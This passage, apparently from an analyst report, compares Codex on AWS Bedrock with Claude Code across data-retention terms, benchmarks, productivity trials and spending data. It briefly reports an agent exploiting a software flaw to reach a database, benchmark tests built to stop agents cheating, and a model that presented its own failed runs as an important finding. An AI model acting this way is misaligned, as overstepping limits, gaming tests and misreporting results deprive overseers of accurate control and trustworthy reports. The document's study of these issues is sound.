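OpenAI used the dispute to set itself apart. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep offering zero retention for its strongest models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The system looks for patterns across related requests. In zero-retention deployments, those requests stay in storage that the customer controls. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI receives only the type and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to show OpenAI the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic in its headline. By late November, OpenAI's API documentation listed the system as an option for customers.

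Anthropic changed its position on 1 September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1. AWS now requires `aws_review` for both that model and Fable 5 on Bedrock, so AWS keeps prompts and outputs and carries out any human review itself. AWS no longer shares any Bedrock customer's content with a model developer, even if the customer never changed the old `provider_data_share` setting.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the same day and promised eligible customers zero retention until the system was ready. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) presented this as a reversal after pressure from large customers. The headline is broader than the terms, since customers who don't qualify must still accept 30 days' retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that the June policy also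 still applied to subscribers outside the enterprise plans.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves the stored conversations into the customer's cloud account. A bank that uses Claude Code on Bedrock could keep them in its own Amazon S3 storage, encrypt them with its own keys and log every access. Automated software scans a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyberweapons or signs of stolen employee credentials.

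When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team receives the alert and looks up the conversations in its own storage. According to Pogorelec, AWS operates the safeguards for Bedrock customers and the data stays in AWS's environment. Staff at AWS and Anthropic can't read the conversations, and neither company uses them for training.

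The system can also catch agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. That makes it useful to a company that trusts its employees more than its agents. It seems less suited to catching a customer that intends harm, because the alerts go to the customer, according to Anthropic's announcement. This may be one reason for restricting who can join.

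Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but customers pay their cloud company to store, read and move the data. Customers can choose which parts of the safeguards to use, and no part changes the model's behaviour, price or rate limits.

The safeguards are now available, including on Bedrock, but only as a public beta for eligible organisations. Bonifacic (2026) reported the release on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Customers with interim zero retention should act soon, because AWS's early-November terms end that arrangement on 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all traffic to the Fable models for up to 30 days. AWS also limited the interim offer to internal use, which should cover a company's own developers but probably not a product it sells.

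### Claude models outside the dispute

The June rule never covered most use of Claude Code on Bedrock. Anthropic applied it only to Mythos-class models, its most capable group, and AWS made no change for Claude models released before Fable 5, so the terms for Opus 4.8, Sonnet and Haiku stayed the same in June. AWS now gives Opus 4.8 as an example of a model for which it doesn't keep customers' data, whatever mode the customer has set.

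Newer models outside the Fable family appear to have similar terms. Claude Code's default model on Bedrock, Opus 5.5, isn't among the models for which AWS requires human review. Administrators can confirm its terms with the API call that lists permitted modes.

If a developer chooses a Fable model on Bedrock, the 30-day rule also covers the files Claude Code reads when it searches the codebase, because it searches with the same model.

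Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS, so it holds any data retained there. A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers can review flagged conversations, and Anthropic records each time one opens a conversation. Customers set retention separately for each workspace, so a company could allow it for one team's experiments with Fable and keep zero retention for everyone else. Anthropic says zero retention for Claude Code on its own enterprise plan doesn't carry over to Bedrock, because Bedrock follows AWS's terms.

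### Terms in early December 2026

None of the routes in this table allows training on business customers' code unless the customer agrees to it.

| Model and route | Kept by default | Who may read it | Does the developer receive it? | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Codex on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Software only | No | On request, if eligible |
| OpenAI models in Codex with an OpenAI API key | All traffic, up to 30 days | OpenAI, within its terms | Yes | With OpenAI's approval |
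| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if flagged | No | Through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, if eligible |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | No one | No | Standard |
| Claude Fable models on Claude Platform on AWS | All traffic, 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged | Yes | Through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, if eligible |

For a company that wants the strongest available model and has no special agreement, Codex on Bedrock is the more private choice, because AWS keeps only flagged requests to OpenAI's models but keeps everything sent to Fable. If Opus 4.8 is good enough for the company, Claude offers stricter privacy than any OpenAI model that Codex supports on Bedrock.

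Some organisations can't let their code leave their premises. On 2 December, AWS began offering Claude inside customers' own data centres, on machines that AWS installs and operates. The customer provides the space and power, and the model processes prompts on site. Amazon named Akbank, Forlex and Petrobras among the organisations looking at this option. Few companies would make such a large investment for a coding agent alone.

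### Did customers switch agents?

There is evidence that the June terms deterred companies from using Fable 5, but none that those companies moved from Claude Code to Codex. Willing reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the new models and that Microsoft had restricted their use internally. A German developer on Reddit called the terms "a deal breaker". Neither account gives customer numbers or names a company that switched coding agents.

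Companies could also keep Claude Code and stay on Opus 4.8, which meant giving up some capability but avoided the work of switching agents. Large customers negotiated as well. Anthropic said it developed the new safeguards with more than 100 of them and held discussions with every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Stripe, the payments company, publicly endorsed the result and plans to keep its conversation logs in its own AWS environment.

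Anthropic announced the change 13 days after OpenAI promised zero retention, so competition may have led it to move faster. But Anthropic designed the system with that many customers, so it almost certainly started work before OpenAI's announcement.

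## Benchmarks and controlled experiments

Benchmarks measure how many set tasks an agent completes, while controlled experiments measure whether developers finish their own work faster with an agent. Most published results cover Codex as a whole, so testing whether it performs equally well on Bedrock requires running the same tasks through Bedrock and OpenAI's own service.

### How Terminal-Bench sets and grades tasks

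Terminal-Bench is a public benchmark of long command-line tasks in software, machine learning, security and other technical fields. An agent gets a written instruction, a time limit and a container, which is an isolated computing environment with its own files and programs. The agent may use the internet but is told not to look up solutions.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 makes cheating harder by keeping its tests in a separate container, where the agent can't reach or edit them. For example, if the task is to recover the records in a damaged database, the benchmark's software copies a snapshot of the database into that container after the agent stops and runs the tests there.

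Each task goes through trials before the team adds it. A strong agent attempts the task, another program applies a known solution, and a third tries to pass the tests by cheating. If the known solution fails, the tests are probably wrong, and if the cheat passes, they are too weak. Specialists also check that the instructions match what the tests require.

Benchmarks can still contain mistakes. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, some gave agents too little time or computing power, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests. After the fixes, the score of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%, although neither the model nor the harness had changed.

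A Terminal-Bench score means little without its version number. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on the harder version 3.0. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents a flat eight hours for each of the remaining 66. Two of the removed tasks had public solutions, which is a risk for any benchmark that publishes its tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the leaderboard runs, but anyone can inspect the tasks and the fixes.

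Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. FrontierCode, a private benchmark from Cognition, is meant to measure maintainability by assessing whether the maintainers of a real open-source project would accept the agent's change. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, so it has an interest in how the industry measures quality. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of FrontierCode with 132 tasks. According to its *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, a change that fails any essential check scores zero, and one that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the less important checks.

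### Scores of recent models

The data company Snorkel AI, which has helped repair Terminal-Bench's tasks, publishes a leaderboard that lists the harness and the cost of each run. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* gives these results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, all at "max" reasoning effort. The last column is calculated by assuming five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, the usual number on Terminal-Bench.

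| Model and harness | Tasks completed | Cost of the run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 64.8% ± 3.1 | $4,700 | about $22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 61.8% ± 2.9 | $7,300 | about $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 58.2% ± 2.8 | $3,300 | about $17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 58.2% ± 3.1 | $600 | about $3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 57.9% ± 3.8 | $6,200 | about $32 |

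The bottom three scores are too close to rank. Opus 5.5 leads them by more than six points, about twice the margin of error on its own score, so Claude Code was probably the better agent on these tasks in early autumn. But GPT-6.1 Sol cost about an eighth as much to run as Opus 5.5. The cheaper model may be better value for a developer who checks every change anyway and can easily ask for a second attempt.

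The companies have since released newer flagships. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks GPT-6.2 Astra third at 64.1%, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (67.2%) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%). Claude Fable 5.2 isn't in the top three. Artificial Analysis doesn't name the harness next to these scores, so a different test set-up may explain part of the rise from GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% on Snorkel's leaderboard.

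Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index with a score of 65, but only some of the index's nine tests are about coding. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports averages of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, with a wait of more than four minutes before the first output. A developer waiting for a bug fix would probably choose a faster model, but the delay matters less for a migration that runs overnight.

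General rankings can also hide a weakness in coding. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Astra led 166 to 164 overall but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra had a similar result on the research firm SemiAnalysis's GDPx, a benchmark of 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but called it "bad at SWE" (software engineering).

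Kan and colleagues also consider Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models, but the benchmark's own team sees plenty of room for improvement. The leading models still fail about a third of the tasks, though the top three on Artificial Analysis's list are only 3.1 points apart. A buyer can use such a list to rule out weak models, but not to choose among the strongest.

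Safety refusals affect scores too. Some testers count a refusal as a failure, while others pass the task to a different model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives an extreme example from the testing company Vals AI. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. Fable 5's average across all of Vals AI's tests hardly changed between the two methods. Companies that do security or biology work should therefore check refusal rates as well as scores, while a company that builds shopping websites can probably ignore refusal rates.

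### The same model in different harnesses

Because Codex and Claude Code use different models, a comparison between them can't separate the quality of the harness from that of the model. Some testers have therefore run one model in several harnesses. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 completed 83.4% of tasks in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness built by the benchmark's team. Fable 5 completed 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Each model did better in its developer's harness, though for Fable 5 the difference is close to the margin of error.

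Results for GPT-5.5 vary even more when different companies run the test. OpenAI reported 88.0% on version 2.1. Anthropic measured about 81% with a small harness called mini-SWE-agent, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The four results for GPT-5.5 span almost ten points, more than the gap between the top and bottom of Snorkel's table. Buyers should compare scores only within one tester's list and be especially careful when a seller puts its own result beside a competitor's.

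The harness seems to have made less difference for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 87.4% in Codex, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, and 87.27% in Terminus 2, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Newer models may depend less on the harness. Version 2.1 may also have become too easy to show a difference, since both set-ups failed only about 11 of the 89 tasks.

Vals AI ran all of its top four models in Terminus 2, which makes them easier to compare. Opus 5.5 scored 87.64%, about a third of a task more than GPT-6 Astra. It cost less per test than Astra ($0.50 against $1.34) but took longer (6 minutes 23 seconds against 4 minutes 34 seconds). On Snorkel's leaderboard, Opus 5.5 cost more than Astra, probably because it used 8 billion tokens and Astra used 1.5 billion. Which model is cheaper can depend on task length and effort setting, so a company should measure cost on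 its own kind of work.

Amazon stated in its October results that Strands, its open-source harness for building agents, cuts the cost of agent tasks by 32% compared with other harnesses that use the same models, with equal or better accuracy. A harness can plausibly do this, for example by sending shorter tool descriptions or removing old command output from the conversation. But Amazon didn't name the tasks, models or competing harnesses there, so the 32% may come from a comparison with inefficient harnesses, and Strands might not save anything compared with Codex.

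The claim also has little bearing on the choice between Codex and Claude Code, because Strands is a harness for companies that build their own agents. Such a company could test the figure by running the same jobs in Strands and in its current harness. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's index compared coding agents more fairly. Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* describes running the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code, Cursor's command-line program and the open-source agent Opencode. The November edition lists its harness comparison as "Coming soon".

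### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing charts, analysing data and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). People graded the results by hand against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements.

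Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two in its index of benchmark results. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard.

A model that scores 65% can't necessarily do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) explains that the requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and that a manager would still reject or revise the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. The code ran, so an automatic test of the program might not have caught the wrong conclusion.

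These results give coding teams a reason to check an agent's work closely when the task is loosely defined, such as deciding how to restructure an old system. They are weaker evidence about ordinary bug fixes, because only part of the test involved code, and Hong and colleagues found in October that models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

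From February to June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran an early randomised trial of AI tools on developers' own projects. The trial predates most of the agents now on sale and is useful today mainly for its method. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

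Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Their mistake is a reason to be careful with any developer's own estimate of time saved.

The codebases were large and unusual, and their maintainers already knew them very well. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, which attempts to implement most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. A new employee working on an unfamiliar billing system might have gained much more from the same tools.

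METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Dubach gives the results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that posts describing this as an 18% productivity gain were mistaken. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

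The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has a two-day migration that an agent could finish in an hour, and a small bug that takes 20 minutes either way. If she submits only the bug, the trial can't measure the time AI would have saved on the migration.

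The first trial also had some of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The participant also held back large open-ended projects, on which AI might have helped more. It is also hard to tell how long each task took when a developer supervises several agents at once.

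METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. But it based that view on conversations with participants, and described its data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. The trials don't support the claim that agents save 18% of developers' time, or the claim that current agents slow developers down.

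### Experiments in companies

Randomised trials inside companies have been more favourable, but most tested older tools. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pooled three experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. Developers who used it completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

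Google ran a smaller trial in 2024 with 96 of its engineers, who all did the same realistic task with or without AI features. It estimated that AI cut the time taken by about 21%, again with a wide margin of error. Using a single task avoids METR's problem of developers choosing which tasks to submit, but it also means the result may not hold for other kinds of work.

Evidence on agents comes mostly from quasi-experiments, which compare groups that researchers didn't assign at random. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies after Cursor made its agent the default in its editor. Companies that already used Cursor merged about 39% more pull requests than expected from the trend at companies that didn't use it. The comparison controls for changes that affected both groups, such as a holiday or a general rise in hiring, but it can't fully control for differences between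 them. For example, companies that adopt new tools early may also be growing faster.

A pull request is also a poor unit of value, since a team can split one large change into three small ones. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by He, Miller and colleagues, suggests that extra output can come with lower code quality. It compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar ones that hadn't. The adopters produced much more code at first, but that increase faded within a few months, while increases in code complexity and warnings from automated checks persisted.

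Together, these studies suggest that many company teams are likely to gain some output, but they don't reliably measure the gain from Codex or Claude Code with the models of late 2026. A company could measure its own gain by giving agents to randomly chosen teams a few months before the rest, then comparing how long planned work takes from start to release and how often changes cause faults. Assigning whole teams makes it harder for developers to pick easy tasks for one condition. The company would have to start before everyone has an agent, because METR's experience suggests that few developers will give one up afterwards.

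### Comparing Bedrock with the direct route

Public benchmark scores don't show whether Codex works as well on Bedrock as on OpenAI's own service. The leaderboards from Terminal-Bench, Snorkel AI and Vals AI list the model and the harness but not the service that ran the model. Artificial Analysis estimates the time per task from a model's speed on its developer's own service or its median speed across suppliers, so its figures don't isolate Bedrock's performance either.

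Code quality should be similar when the Codex version, model and reasoning effort are the same, although the missing tools could affect it. Queueing at busy times could also slow the work down. An extra two-second wait on each request would add 80 seconds to a forty-request session. AWS promotes cross-Region inference for handling more requests at busy times, but HKU SPACE's *ICYMI* (2026), a repost of an AWS round-up, gives no measurements.

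Web access could also affect the results, because an agent that can look up a new error message may solve a problem that one without search can't. Amazon added built-in web search for OpenAI's models on Bedrock in the autumn, though its announcement didn't mention Codex. A fair test should confirm that search works on both routes or turn it off on both.

A company can run that test with bugs it has already fixed. It takes the code as it was before each fix, asks Codex to solve the problem, then runs the tests its developers wrote for the real fix. SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software projects, works much the same way. The Belgian research institute imec used 64 of its tasks to compare Claude Code, Codex and a third harness, Pi, with the same open models in each. To compare routes instead, a company would keep Codex and the model fixed and change only the provider in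 the settings file.

Small trials are better at finding differences in speed than in quality. If Codex completes a share *p* of the tasks and the company makes *n* attempts on each route, the margin of error on the difference between the routes is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With a success rate of 60% and 60 attempts per route, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. The company would need about 740 attempts per route to reduce it to five points. Using the same tasks on both routes reduces the noise somewhat, but a difference of two or three points would still be very hard to detect.

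Delays and errors are easier to measure, because every attempt contains dozens of requests. The company should alternate between the routes throughout the working day, so that a busy hour affects both equally. For each request, it should record the time to the first output, the total time, any error and the number of tokens read from the cache. If Bedrock is slower only at certain hours, queueing is a likely cause. If Bedrock costs more than the other route at every hour, and the difference exceeds the 10% regional surcharge, the company should check whether caching is working.

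## Usage counts, spending data and surveys

Neither OpenAI nor Amazon appears to have published how many people use Codex on Bedrock, how many tokens they use or what they pay. The public figures are broader, covering Codex across all access routes, all of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, or Bedrock as a whole. Spending data and developer surveys give a better idea of how Codex compares with its rivals, but they don't separate customers who use it through Bedrock from those who get it directly from OpenAI either.

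### OpenAI's growth on Bedrock

OpenAI said at re:Invent that, in less than six months on Bedrock, its models had grown faster than any other provider's. This is the closest thing to a figure for Codex on Bedrock.

OpenAI didn't say whether it had compared tokens, customers or revenue, or whether "faster" meant a higher percentage or a larger absolute increase. It also didn't say whether it had compared its first six months with other developers' first six months or with their growth over the same part of 2026.

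If OpenAI meant a percentage, even modest use by November would be a huge increase on the near-zero level in June. These invented numbers show how a supplier can grow very fast and stay small:

| | Tokens a day in June | Tokens a day in November | Growth | Share in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 1 billion | 40 billion | 40 times | 2.6% |
| Established supplier | 500 billion | 1,500 billion | 3 times | 97.4% |

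The new supplier grew much faster in percentage terms, but it added 39 billion tokens a day, compared with 1,000 billion for the established supplier. If a quarter of the new supplier's tokens came from its coding agent, that agent would account for less than 1% of all use.

OpenAI's wording could also refer to the absolute increase. In that case, its models would have added more use than Anthropic's in six months and would already account for a large part of Bedrock use.

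Neither reading gives Codex's share of OpenAI's growth on Bedrock. Amazon lists three ways to use GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock: through Bedrock's APIs, through Codex and through ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on the model adds to that growth even if none of its developers has installed Codex.

### Bedrock's growth in the third quarter

Amazon reported that customers used nearly 17 times as many tokens on Bedrock in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Spending by Fortune 500 companies rose nearly sevenfold. Both figures cover every model and every use, so they include Claude Code, chatbots and document processing as well as Codex.

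Amazon's figures don't give a reliable estimate of the change in the average price of a token, because they cover tokens for all customers but spending for only 500 companies. Smaller customers may have driven much of the growth in tokens, so the 59% fall implied by dividing seven by 17 may be wrong. Prices did fall during the year. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, by the payments company Ramp, put the drop since March at 41%.

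Token counts also exaggerate how much more work the models do, because agents resend so much text. In the forty-request logging job, only about 4% of the input tokens were new. Amazon didn't say whether its total includes tokens read from a cache.

Amazon hasn't disclosed Bedrock's revenue, but Millward reported that Jassy called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history. That implies revenue of at least a few billion dollars a year, compared with an annualized $184 billion for AWS as a whole.

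### How OpenAI counts Codex users

OpenAI has published many user counts for Codex in 2026, but it changed what it counted in July.

| Date in 2026 | Active users | Products covered |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | More than 4 million a week | Codex |
| 2 June | More than 5 million a week | Codex |
| 16 July | More than 9 million, period not stated | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 5 August | 10 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
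| October | More than 40 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The April figure of 4 million weekly active users appeared in the announcement of the AWS preview, according to Vaughan's *Codex at Four Million* (2026). The figure covers Codex users everywhere, and almost nobody could use Codex on Bedrock yet. Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* reported that Codex had passed 3 million only two weeks before it reached 4 million.

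In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that about 20% of Codex users were knowledge workers, meaning non-developers who use it for things like reports and spreadsheets. The other 4 million or so users were mostly developers. Constellation Research, in *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026), thought OpenAI published the report to win back attention from Anthropic while both companies prepared to go public.

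On 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, moved the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. From then on, OpenAI counted users of Codex and ChatGPT Work together. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 pointed out in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that OpenAI hadn't explained how recently someone had to use the products, or what they had to do, to count as active.

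The 10 million in August, which an OpenAI manager gave in Haranas's *OpenAI's New AWS Director On 'Significant' Codex, ChatGPT And Bedrock Opportunity* (2026), therefore doesn't continue the series from April and June, so it doesn't show that Codex use doubled between June and August. The total is consistent with growth of 20%, if 6 million people used Codex and another 4 million used only ChatGPT Work, or of 80%, if 9 million used Codex.

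OpenAI also gave people more free use in those weeks by resetting usage limits as it passed each milestone and temporarily removing a five-hour limit from three subscription plans. Some of the new users probably came for GPT-5.6 and some for the extra usage, and a weekly count can't show how many stayed.

Codex and OpenAI's work agent are easy to mix up in press reports. 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that the head of Codex said in August it had passed 20 million users. It also cites internal OpenAI data, obtained by CNBC, that put the coding and work agents together at about 20 million. These are probably the same number. The figure of more than 40 million in 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) also covers both products, so it is not a count of software developers.

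It isn't clear whether any of these totals include people who use Codex through Bedrock, since their model requests never reach OpenAI's API. Someone who asks Codex to tidy one spreadsheet also adds as much to a weekly count as an engineer who runs six agents all day.

OpenAI's figures for its own staff are even less useful for comparison. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every number in the paper it covers came from OpenAI. Employees who help build a product and don't pay for it are likely to use it more than anyone else.

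### Revenue and the size of the market

Claude Code has the largest reported revenue of any coding agent. Huxiu put its annualised revenue at about $2.5 billion in February 2026, more than $6 billion at the end of March, more than $10 billion at the end of April and more than $14 billion in June.

Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it is well above actual sales when a product is growing quickly. If May's figure was halfway between April's and June's, those figures imply that Claude Code's revenue from February to June was about $3.7 billion. Anthropic's revenue from all products was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to its prospectus (Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

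The figures for other agents differ in kind, age and reliability:

| Agent | Reported figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | More than $14 billion annualised revenue | June 2026 |
| Cursor | More than $2 billion annualised revenue | By May 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4.7 million paying subscribers | January 2026 |
| Codex with ChatGPT Work | More than 40 million weekly users | October 2026 |
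| Kiro | No comparable figure | |

The Cursor figure comes from a developer's blog post, Kim's *AI Coding Market Share 2026*, and the Copilot figure comes from a software vendor's blog, Panto's *Codex AI Statistics*. Both figures are old for such a fast-moving market. Panto also reports more than 20 million Copilot users in mid-2025 and presents the 4.7 million as growth from that number, but the 20 million counts all users and the 4.7 million counts only paying subscribers.

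At the business prices of $19 to $39 a month, Copilot's 4.7 million subscribers would pay roughly $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion a year. The true amount could be lower, because some subscribers have cheaper personal plans, or higher if many exceed their allowance. Either way, Claude Code probably had several times Copilot's revenue by June.

The number of Codex users cannot be converted into spending on Codex, because many users have free accounts or ChatGPT subscriptions that also pay for other things. 虎嗅 noted in August that no public data showed how many Codex users become high-paying business customers. It put total annualised revenue at the end of July at about $65 billion for Anthropic and more than $40 billion for OpenAI, but those totals include chatbots and model access as well as coding agents.

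Estimates of the whole market differ widely. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* valued enterprise coding agents at $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion a year in April 2026. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on company spending up to September, put spending on AI coding at $34 billion. Of this, $24 billion went to agents from the AI labs, up from $1 billion a year earlier. Spending on all other coding products nearly tripled to $10 billion.

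Five months of growth explains some of the difference, but the definitions must differ too. If 虎嗅's figure is right, Claude Code alone had revenue of more than $10 billion a year by the end of April, about as much as Gartner's entire market. Gartner probably left out individual subscribers and some kinds of use. Claude Code's June revenue is 127% of Gartner's upper estimate, so the two figures can't be used to calculate its market share.

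Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of companies' spending on model APIs at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in showing Anthropic ahead. An earlier Menlo figure has also been widely cited. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credited Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding, and Kim attributed the same percentage to Menlo, so both citations may rest on one investor's estimate.

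### What companies pay for: the Ramp AI Index

Ramp provides company cards and pays bills for more than 70,000 US businesses, and it publishes a monthly index of which AI companies those businesses pay. The index is based on purchase records rather than people's memory of what they use, and Ramp doesn't sell a coding agent.

Ramp economist Ara Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, was third at 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. A company can pay more than one supplier.

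Anthropic first passed OpenAI in business adoption in April, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3% (Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*). Ramp's later *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* put them at 42.4% and 39.5%. Both companies rose by more than seven points between the two releases, though most monthly changes are around one point. Ramp probably revised its data or method, so the earlier and later percentages aren't directly comparable. The gap within each release is safer to compare, and it grew from 2.1 points in April to 4.2 in October.

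The index has several limits for anyone interested in coding agents:

- It covers everything a company buys from OpenAI or Anthropic. Engineering teams made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, but some of that would pay for models inside the company's own products.
- A business with one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends $1 million.
- Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies, and many large enterprises use other payment systems, as Сизов (2026) noted in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.
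- A company that buys Codex or Claude Code through Bedrock pays AWS. Ramp would presumably see an AWS bill and miss the agent.

The index could therefore understate both developers, possibly by a lot for Anthropic, which makes much of its revenue through cloud marketplaces. It also can't show whether Bedrock is winning customers for either developer.

Kharazian found that 1% of businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Among 1,000 typical Ramp customers, that would be ten companies. If two average companies among those ten moved all their spending from Claude to OpenAI's models, about 16% of the combined spending would shift from Anthropic to OpenAI, but Anthropic's adoption rate would fall by only 0.2 points.

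OpenAI has done better in Ramp's spending data than in Ramp's customer counts. In October, businesses' spending on OpenAI's tokens grew 2.1% from the month before, while their spending on Anthropic's grew 0.5%. In Ramp's August release, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of all tokens bought and 23% of spending, while Claude Fable 5 accounted for 6% of tokens and 11.4% of spending, according to *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026). On average, a Fable token cost about twice as much as a Sol token.

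Kharazian thought that developers increasingly preferred Sol and that price and data-retention rules had held Fable 5 back. Sizov wrote that this might be an oversimplification, because Anthropic built Fable for a narrower set of tasks. Ramp's figures show that Sol sold well, but not whether its buyers had given up Claude Code.

By autumn, growth in total spending had slowed. Ramp's customers spent 1.65% more on AI in October than in September, while the average price of a token fell 21%. If both figures cover the same purchases, companies bought about 29% more tokens for almost the same money. Bedrock's token count could likewise keep rising quickly while its revenue rises much more slowly.

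### What developers report using

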